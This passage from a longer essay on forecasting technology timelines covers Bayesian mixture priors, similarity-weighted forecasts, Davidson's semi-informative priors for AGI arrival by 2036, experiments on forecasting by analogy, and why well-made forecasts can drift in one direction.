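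If none of the five jumped, the result was 4.75 times as probable under the historical prior as under the vague one. The probability that history is relevant rises from 80% to 95%, and the chance of a jump in the new technology is about 4.5%. If three of the five jumped, the result was about 37 times as probable under the vague prior. The probability that history is relevant then falls from 80% to about 10%, and the chance of a jump rises to 53%. A forecaster who had been certain from the start that history was relevant would have put that chance at 16%.

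Five cases can therefore move a forecast a long way when they contradict a prior that the forecaster had some reason to doubt. How far the forecast moves depends on how strong that doubt was at the start. If the forecaster had given only a 5% chance that history was irrelevant, the same three jumps would have led to a forecast of 43% instead of 53%.

The choice of vague prior in the mixture also matters. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) studies outcomes on a continuous scale, which have no standard vague prior comparable to the uniform one for a rate. It finds that the vague prior's centre, width and shape all strongly affect the results, as does the starting weight. Making the vague prior extremely wide increases the reliance on history, even though it looks cautious. Such a prior spreads its probability over so large a range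 that any particular result gets very little, so the odds favour history even when it fits badly. Making an already very wide prior ten times wider raises the odds in favour of history about tenfold.

For a waiting time, the vague alternative should therefore cover every wait the forecaster takes seriously, but not run from one day to a million years. The combined forecast may then have two peaks, one near the historical waiting times and one elsewhere. Weru and colleagues treat two clear peaks as a sign that the conflict between the old and new evidence remains unresolved, and reporting only the average would hide that conflict.

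Medical researchers often leave these choices unexplained. According to *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a 2026 review, seven of the eleven trials that used a two-level model did not report how they had estimated the variation between studies. Of twelve trials that reduced the weight of old data by a fixed amount, only four explained why they chose that amount. One of the four, a trial of an HIV treatment for children, had asked 13 experienced paediatricians to choose the weight in advance. A forecaster could similarly ask several people how relevant a set of old technologies is before telling them how long each one took.

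### Weighting cases by similarity

The two-level model gives no reason to prefer one old case to another, except that larger trials provide more precise results. Forecasters usually think that some cases are more relevant than others. Economists have developed a way of using such judgments, starting with Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. In their model, a person judges an action by how well it turned out in past situations and gives more weight to situations like the present one. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, apply the idea to predicting a number:

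forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Each y is a past outcome, and each s measures how similar that case is to the new one. If all the similarities are equal, the forecast is the plain average of the past outcomes. If only cases with exactly the same features count, it is the average within a narrow reference class. The formula therefore lets forecasters compromise between broad and narrow classes instead of choosing one.

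Gilboa and colleagues derive the formula from a few conditions on how a person ranks possible predictions. The most important is that if each of two sets of cases makes value A more likely than value B, the two sets combined must do so too. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2012) proves a similar result for probabilities. Someone who accepts the conditions must therefore use some set of weights, but the proofs do not show which.

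With few cases, the estimate depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Suppose one of five past technologies jumped. With equal weights, a new technology has a 20% chance of jumping. If cases are instead weighted by similarity, and the technology that jumped seems three times as similar to the new one as each of the others, the chance is 3/7, or 43%. If it seems half as similar, the chance is 11%.

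Estimates of waiting times are just as sensitive to the weights. For cases of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, averaging the logarithms with equal weights gives an estimate of 28 years. Weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which favour the quick technologies, give 18 years, and reversing them gives 44. Unequal weights also increase chance error, so that each of these weighted averages has as much as a plain average of about 2.9 cases. The extra error is worth accepting only if the heavily weighted cases are better guides. Each average is also a single number, so the forecaster still needs a predictive interval.

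Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2012), in *On the Definition of Objective Probabilities by Empirical Similarity*, propose estimating the weights from the data instead of choosing them by judgment. One method is to predict each past case from the others and choose the weights that make the errors smallest. For example, someone predicting the quality of cars would learn that the manufacturer matters more than the colour.

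Estimating similarity weights from past cases works well for cars because there are so many of them. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) shows that when there are many features and few cases, several sets of weights will probably fit the past equally well. Suppose a forecaster records ten yes-or-no features for each of five technologies, such as whether it needed new physics or government money. There are 1,024 ways to choose which features count but only 52 ways to sort five technologies into groups, so many of those choices must group the old cases identically and make the same errors. They may still place the new technology in different groups. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of revolutions, where experts can know the same history and reasonably make different predictions. Transformative technologies are at least as difficult to predict. Experiments have tested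 whether weighting cases by similarity improves people's forecasts, but a forecaster can't tell which weights are right from the five cases alone.

A weighted average also can't go outside the range of past outcomes. Suppose the four technologies took 80, 40, 20 and 10 years to arrive, in that order. Someone who saw a trend would predict 5 years for the next one, but the formula can't give less than 10. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard the method as suitable for people who have no theory of how the outcomes arise. The trend might be real, but four different waiting times would fall in descending order by luck one time in 24, or one time in 12 if ascending order would have impressed the forecaster equally.

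## Estimating the arrival of a technology that has never existed

A forecaster who doesn't trust any past technology enough to base a timeline on it still knows that people have tried to build AGI for decades without success. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written while he was at Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to estimate a timeline from little more than that. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should have assigned, at the end of 2020, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

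### Laplace's rule

The simplest method uses a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and used a uniform prior for that chance. His answer was (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), as if the person had seen one more sunrise and one failure before the record began.

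For AGI the trials are years and all of them have failed, so after N failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (N + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years by the end of 2020, which gives 1/66 for 2021. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly, so the probability of failing in all sixteen years up to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

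Anyone who applied the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The Jeffreys prior does little better, at 82% within ten years. Neither accounts for the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. This early optimism also inflates the 20% estimate, because the calculation includes no reason for doubt other than the 64 failures.

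### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but let the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first trial succeeds, as judged before any trials. The larger the number of virtual successes, v, the less each failure lowers the estimated chance of success on the next trial. The start time is the date from which failures count, and the trial definition specifies what a single trial is. Laplace's rule, as applied above, sets p at 1/2, v at 1, the start at 1956 and a trial at one calendar year.

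After n failures, the general rule is:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (1/p + n/v)

With v = 1, the yearly chances combine into a simple formula for success within the next m trials:

m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

After 64 years without success, p = 1/2 gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, that the technology arrives in the next 16 years. If p is 1/300, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%.

The term 1/p − 1 is the number of years within which the forecaster originally gave a 50% chance of success, which is 299 years if p is 1/300. In the formula, it acts like extra years of failure. Someone who starts with p = 1/300 therefore makes the same forecast in 2020 as someone who applies Laplace's rule after 362 years of failure.

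The real failures then matter much less. Sixty-four of them cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but they cut a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. Davidson used this to argue against people who think AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for so long. He found that past failure alone could not justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Anyone who gives a lower figure without other evidence must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

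The choice of v makes little difference within a sensible range. Suppose p is 1/100 and fifty years of work fail. The yearly chance then falls to 1/150 if v is 1, 1/600 if v is 0.1, and 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thought 1/600 was too large a drop, because fifty years of failure was not very surprising, and 1/105 too small a drop for someone who knew so little about how hard the problem was. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. With p at 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

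Moving the start time to 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a human brain, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, since one could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the estimate to 0.2%, but gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as 1990. Davidson therefore weighted the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate is about 3%.

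### Where the first-trial probability came from

The first-trial probability matters most, and this is where Davidson used history. He chose four reference classes.

| Reference class | Cases | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | most informative |
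| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | 10 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | 2 | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | a list compiled by AI Impacts | about 1/170 | least informative |

The first class depends on what counts as "feasible". *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. All eleven past examples succeeded, so the list leaves out technologies that have not yet been achieved. Using the examples' median of 75 years without adjustment would make p equal to 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10%. To allow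 for the missing cases, Davidson's conservative estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success in the first century, a judgment that makes p equal to 1/300.

Davidson used the second class to check that his method did not predict too much. If we assign AGI a certain probability because a serious field is trying to build it, we should assign a similar probability to other technologies that serious fields are trying to build. He counted ten such technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in the next ten years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 just meets that limit if each field has already been failing for about a century, because the yearly chance for each technology will have dropped to around 1/200.

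The third class also sets an upper limit. AGI would transform work and society, so it can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative developments in general. Davidson assumed that two such developments had occurred, and that the chance of one in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. He acknowledged that no past development might have had an impact comparable to AGI's, so even two may be too many.

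The mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and combined them by judgment instead of using a formula. His preferred range for p was 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and he thought people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. Counting calendar years from 1956, p = 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036 and p = 1/100 gives 8.9%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability. That is the chance of AGI by 2036, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 is about 0.3%.)

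### Counting researchers and computation

A count of calendar years doesn't measure how much research was done in them. Davidson's second definition of a trial was therefore a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. To connect this with the earlier estimate, he assumed that the calendar version described a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers.

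At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159, and the next 16 count as about 40. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar figure. The chance rises, even though past failures also count for more, because the number of coming trials more than doubles while the 299 years of initial doubt stay the same.

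The third definition was a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. Davidson started with the amount of computation one dollar would have bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on computation for its language model GPT-3. He assumed that the price would fall by another factor of 100 by 2036, and considered two possibilities for the largest budget by then, $100 million and $100 billion.

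Davidson also had to decide how much computation to treat as equivalent to a given amount of research. In one image-recognition test, better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years, while total research effort roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With p at 1/300, this gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 under the smaller budget and 13% under the larger.

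Davidson's central figure for this definition rose to 15% after he added some comparisons with biology. One used the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, and another used the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. The evolutionary version started counting only when developers could afford to run something like a human brain for two weeks, which excluded nearly all the past failures. Davidson admitted that these comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. They depend on ideas about how AGI might work, which the person in isolation was not supposed to use.

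| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest project | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036. The late start is 2000 for the first two rows. For computation, the central and high figures already give half their weight to a late start.

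### The forecast made in 2021

Davidson then averaged over different versions of the rule. His central forecast started with a weight of 30% on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. Impossibility needs its own weight because every version of the rule implies that AGI will eventually arrive if the trials continue forever. He then updated the weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020, which reduced the weight on versions that had assigned a high probability to its arrival by then.

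The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 was 1%, which assumed a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computation and a 20% initial weight on impossibility. His high estimate was 18%, which assumed a first-trial probability of 1/100, faster growth in research and spending, and heavy weights on late starts, researchers and computation.

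Forecasters can also check p by allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster initially gives this a 20% chance and counts calendar years as trials. If p is 1/300, the 64 failed years raise that chance to only 23%. If p is 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because a forecaster that optimistic would have expected success long ago. Davidson found such a large shift implausible and took it as a reason to prefer lower values of p.

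### Objections and replies

A constant chance of success is unrealistic. A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that technology presumably improves over time, making AGI more likely. Davidson agreed that AGI was more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957. He tried a model in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, each with its own first-trial probability. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades, then slowly declines.

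If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, requiring two tasks raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. More tasks make early success less likely, so more of the fixed 25% must fall later in the century. But this reasoning holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. If three independent tasks are still unfinished after 64 years, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of completion by 2036, the chance of finishing all three by then is 0.8%. Assuming a constant chance is therefore a tolerable simplification for Davidson's isolated forecaster, but a poor one for anyone who knows what tasks remain.

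A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless", because there is no clear-cut first trial that anyone could give a sensible probability. A forecaster can instead choose the chance of success over fifty or a hundred years and calculate p from that, as Davidson did with his 25%. This makes the question easier to think about, but the forecaster still has to justify the chosen figure.

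Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on how one divides time into trials. The 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gives a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 48%, and finer divisions bring the answer closer to 50%. They disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

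Sevilla and Erdil recommend the answer that the rule approaches as the trials become infinitely short. After T years without success, it is:

chance of success in the next t years = t ÷ (T + t)

For AGI this gives 16/80, or 20%, so the correction makes almost no difference after 64 years. The formula is as overconfident as the original about a young field. After one year of work, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year and a 91% chance within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against relying on it when success is likely to take a long time and the record is short, and consider approaches like Davidson's better in such cases.

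Davidson's rule avoids the problem as long as the forecaster first sets the chance of success over a definite period. For example, a 10% chance in the first twenty years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/181 if each trial is a year, or 1/2161 if each trial is a month. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance of success in the next sixteen years.

The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, and the delay between first conceiving a technology and building it, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson did not work out what first-trial probabilities these classes imply. One reviewer, the economist behind the growth-mode forecasts, distinguished papers that state their assumptions and conclusions at the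 start from papers that scatter key assumptions throughout, so that readers have to search for them (Hanson, 2020, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*). Davidson published a calculator that lets readers enter their own inputs, which helps with this, but they still have to decide which classes are relevant.

A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson replied to such examples that the inputs would differ. For alchemy, a forecaster would choose a much earlier start, count very few current researchers and give more weight to impossibility. These adjustments are reasonable, but someone could use the same freedom to reach almost any answer they wanted. Applying the method to ten technologies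 at once, as Davidson did in his second class, guards against this better than adjusting the inputs for one technology at a time.

### What such a prior is still good for

Davidson's 8% forecast, made in 2021, deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. Even then, he thought the method overstated the chance of AGI in the next few years. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025, based on the technology at the time, lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

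Since then the calendar-year version has become even less suitable as a forecast. With p at 1/300, it gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years after 2026 if AGI has not arrived by then. The figure was bound to fall from 4.2% as the deadline approached, regardless of what AI systems learned to do. Far more specific evidence about AI now exists, so no one should use either figure as their current probability.

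The prior can still be used to work out how strong the specific evidence would have to be. Someone who starts at 8% and now gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 must give that evidence a likelihood ratio of about 11.5. Other people can then argue about whether the evidence is that strong. With the compute version of the prior, they would first have to remove from the evidence any facts about computing that the prior already counts.

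Davidson's method is more useful the less people know about a technology. He recommends it when there are no close precedents, no good measure of progress so far, and great uncertainty about how hard the remaining problems are. Transistor counts followed a steady trend, so a forecaster could extend that trend instead. A large settlement on Mars would have visible precursors long before it existed, and the method would be better suited to predicting when the precursors would appear.

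Suppose researchers have spent thirty years on a technology of the suitable kind without success. A forecaster who originally gave it a 25% chance of success in the first century of research should now give it a 5.7% chance in the next twenty years. If the original figure was 50%, the chance is about 13%.

Davidson also proposed testing the method on a list of technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter greatly in the twentieth century.

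## Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Researchers have tested forecasting by analogy on questions that resolve much sooner than Davidson's, such as how a strike will end or how many DVD players people will buy. Analogies helped in most of these experiments, but several tested them under more favorable conditions than a technology forecaster has.

### Eight disguised conflicts

People who look for an analogy tend to stop at the first one that supports what they already expect. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tried to prevent this by dividing the work between experts and an administrator. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates their similarity to the new situation from 0 to 10, and matches each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, which in this experiment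 was to use the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telecommunications company, listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank had sold for about the price first offered, so the administrator forecast that the telecommunications company would too.

The experiment used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, with three to six possible outcomes each. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

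| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telecommunications takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
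| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The averages cover 106 unaided forecasts and 97 from analogies. But according to their 2004 working paper, Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and 44 of the "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had tried to think of analogies and failed. In the takeover and the dam dispute, all the unaided forecasts came from these experts. The 92% to 50% result therefore compares experts who could think of an analogy with experts who could not.

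The published counts allow a fairer comparison that leaves out those two conflicts and counts every expert under the method they were asked to use. The result is about 43% for analogies and 32% for unaided judgment. Analogies still have an advantage, but it is now based on six conflicts.

Experts who offered a single analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who offered two or more. Among experts who had two or more and also had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60%. That last group produced only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so the chance error is at least ten percentage points. The group also selected itself. People who can recall several similar disputes, including one they lived through, may know more about disputes and forecast them better by any method. (Length of career does not explain the result, since experts with five or more years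 in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.)

The rule used only the closest analogy, so the extra analogies did not help by balancing one another out. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%, whether they counted the analogies equally or weighted them by similarity. Having several analogies to choose from may have helped experts find a good match, or the experts who thought of several may just have known more.

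The fixed rule did help. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same analogies produced forecasts that were right 45% of the time.

### Later tests of structured analogies

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reports a partial replication in which 55 experts were recruited to forecast the results of two government schemes in a European Union country. One subsidised laptops for students and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts forecast unaided, and twenty listed and rated analogies before making their own forecasts. Analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% on average. The experts recalled only about one analogy each, and those who recalled two or three forecast more accurately.

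Groups appeared to do much better. Ten experts who forecast anonymously in two rounds, with feedback in between, improved on unaided accuracy by 27%, and five who discussed their analogies over dinner improved on it by 54%. But only one group met over dinner, and it answered only five questions, which is very little evidence about groups in general. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. Experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time, and those who consulted others were right 42% of the time.

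Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2022), in *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a past European space mission. The students had to predict what share of its five scientific objectives the mission would achieve, choosing from five bands, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Unaided, 22.6% chose correctly. When the same students tried again two days later using analogies, 27.3% did. Small groups then discussed the question, and 57.1% of the groups reached the right answer.

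Litsiou and colleagues describe the change from 22.6% to 27.3% as an improvement of about 20%. Those percentages are 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the percentage rose only because some students missed the second session. The group result is four groups out of seven, and by then the students were on their third attempt at the question and had laptops with internet access. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that analogies help on their own, and it can't separate the effect of discussion from those of practice and searching online.

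### Investments and films

The tests described so far let experts use whatever cases they could remember. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) compared relying on memory with a more systematic search. In its study of private-equity decisions, a reference class performed better than a few analogies familiar to the investor.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity group first forecast the return on one of its current investments by tracing the steps needed to meet the investment's targets. The median forecast was about 50%. The group then filled in a table of similar investments, with their average returns and their quality relative to the current one. The forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. A gap that large is a good reason to reconsider the forecast, although only the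 eventual return could show which figure was closer.

Lovallo and his colleagues also forecast the box-office revenue of films. Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that they built a reference class of 40 films by matching genre, actors and story line. After seeing a poster and a short description of the new film, people rated its similarity to the others. The researchers added these ratings to a regression, a statistical formula that already used facts such as the film's budget. The average error was 25%, and they report that their method, called similarity-based forecasting, beat regression models.

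Lovallo offered the method to the head of a film studio, who estimated the studio's average error at 100% and said it usually based a forecast on one earlier film, or two at most. The studio head gave the example of expecting $100 million and taking $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of only 50% of the forecast, so the method's improvement may be smaller than it sounds. The studio head declined the offer, not wanting evidence that a different choice of films would have been better.

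The film study is the best evidence here that judgments of similarity contain useful information, though it used far more cases than a technology forecaster has.

### Borrowing a sales curve from earlier products

A company about to launch a new device has no sales history to extend, so it may use the sales curve of an older product. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this method on American consumer electronics. They used 23 products from before 1995, including colour televisions and fax machines, to forecast the sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones.

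They used the Bass model, which assumes that some people buy a new product independently and others copy earlier buyers:

new buyers per year = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × people who have not yet bought

Here p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. Goodwin and colleagues took both numbers from the older products. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's average annual sales.

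| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| The best single analogy, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 older products | 53% |

Choosing the most similar product was not reliably better than choosing one at random. The researchers compared products on thirteen features, including portability, price and whether people used them for entertainment. A good match often existed, as the 30% figure shows, but the forecasters could not have recognised it in advance. Some of the thirteen features may have been irrelevant and may have obscured the effect of the useful ones.

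Averaging several products helped, although using more than five or six added little. Consumers took up the later products faster than the older ones. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet had strengthened word of mouth, or that prices were falling more quickly. Averaging cancels differences among the older products, but it can't correct for a change that separates all of them from the new ones. Even a regression that related q to the products' features underestimated q by 0.26 on average, when most values lay between 0 and 1.

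The conflict results seem to support using the closest case, while the electronics results seem to support combining several. This may be partly because the experiments involved different kinds of outcome. Sales curves can be averaged, so one that is too high can offset one that is too low, but a strike and a negotiated settlement have no useful average. Waiting times can also be averaged, so the electronics result is the better guide for a timeline. A forecaster with several plausible cases should combine them unless there is a strong causal reason to prefer one.

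### When there are thousands of cases

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, criticise Green and Armstrong's study and Lovallo's for letting people choose the cases, because people may choose whatever comes to mind easily. Theising, Wied and Ziggel instead built reference classes automatically. To forecast a company's growth, they found earlier companies that were similar to it on one measure and used the whole spread of those companies' later growth as the forecast.

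Theising and colleagues tested this on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. With about 300,000 yearly records, they could use past accuracy to determine which features mattered. Past operating margins (profit as a share of sales) gave particularly good forecasts. Fewer than half the firms survived long enough for a ten-year test, so the problem of missing outcomes remains even in a dataset this large.

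Construction planners also use reference classes widely, and Britain requires them for government transport projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method. Most of the comparisons favour it, including one covering 420 building projects in Turkey. In another, reference classes gave the best forecasts early in a project, but statistical models did better once the design was finished. In Iceland, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt the method for transport projects, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

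Construction forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and past overruns show roughly how much to add to a new estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues note that critics blame many overruns on complexity and ordinary error instead of bias. Technology forecasts are not always too optimistic. The AI forecasts that Todd scored underestimated progress, so adding a standard allowance for delay would have made them less accurate.

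Finding suitable cases is difficult. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) gave 199 people and eight language models two stories and two business problems that the stories might help to solve. Even after a hint that an analogy might be useful, people found only 20–40% of the valid matches, though 70–75% of the matches they made were correct. The models found nearly all the valid matches but often added false ones that sounded coherent. The study tested problem-solving rather than forecasting, and its models dated from 2025 or earlier, but it suggests using a language model to lengthen the list of candidate technologies, then checking separately whether each one shares a relevant cause with the new case.

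### Applying the results to technology timelines

Green and Armstrong's 60% accuracy figure is the one most likely to mislead a technology forecaster, because it covers only forecasts by people with direct experience of their closest analogy. Forecasts that relied on second-hand analogies were right 37% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Nobody alive helped to build the first power stations, so a forecaster who uses early electrification as an analogy knows it only from books and belongs in the second-hand group.

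The conflict questions also left out timing. Experts had to say whether the takeover would succeed, but not when. Goodwin and colleagues did forecast sales year by year, but for products that companies had already launched. They also fitted each product's final market size to its actual later sales, which a real forecaster could not have known. Their results are about how fast a technology spreads, so they give only indirect evidence about when one will first work.

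The most relevant test of timing that Green and Armstrong cite is a 1994 experiment in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who recalled similar tasks and related them to the new one were about twice as likely as usual to finish by the time they had predicted. They were forecasting their own work on a familiar kind of task, as Kahneman's curriculum team was, whereas a technology that nobody has built is much less familiar.

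A timeline also needs a realistic range, but most of these experiments scored single answers. In the study of government policies, the unaided experts' ranges were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but contained it only 38% of the time. Thinking of more cases does not guarantee a wide enough range, so a forecaster still has to calculate the predictive interval.

The structured procedure is still worth using because it is quick. Experts working alone in the conflict experiment typically took about 30 minutes. To forecast a timeline, experts could list and rate past technologies in the same way, and an administrator could combine the waiting times by a fixed rule. Five or six cases is a reasonable target, although that number comes from consumer electronics, where the products differed from one another much less than steam engines and atomic bombs do.

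A closer test would use the design of the electronics experiment to test forecasts of arrival dates. Researchers could list technologies that people were trying to build in 1950, including those that still do not exist, and forecast each one using only earlier cases. The small number of technologies would limit what they could learn. If one method forecast 46% of twenty technologies correctly and another forecast 32% of a separate twenty correctly, the 14-point difference would be slightly smaller than its typical chance error.

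## Why a sound forecast may drift steadily in one direction

Most of those experiments scored a forecast once, but people revise a technology timeline for years, and the revisions often all go the same way. For example, the forecast probability might fall by a few percentage points each year that the technology doesn't arrive. This drift can mean the forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence, but it can also occur when the forecaster handles the evidence perfectly.

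The size of a forecaster's revisions also shows little about whether the technology develops gradually or in jumps. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump, but someone in 1920 who gave them a small chance of arriving in each of the next fifty years would have slightly lowered their probability of a bomb by 1970 after each year without one. Batteries improve a little each year, but a forecaster who predicted this year's improvement exactly has no reason to revise anything. If the same forecaster learned that a company had secretly made ten years of small improvements, they should make a large revision that day.

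### What a forecaster can expect to believe later

Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. For a hypothesis A and possible pieces of evidence e, exactly one of which will turn up, the proof takes two lines:

average later probability = sum of P(e) × P(A given e)

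= sum of P(A and e) = P(A)

The first line assumes the forecaster will follow Bayes' theorem after seeing the evidence. The second adds up all the ways A could be true.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. That person should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. They still shouldn't raise it in advance, because the likely rise of one percentage point is balanced by a 1% chance of a fall from 99% to zero.

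The property does limit how far a forecaster should expect a forecast to move. As Carlsmith points out, the chance you assign to your probability growing x-fold should be at most one in x. A forecaster who gives a technology a 4% chance of arriving within ten years should think it at most 25% likely that this figure will ever reach 16%.

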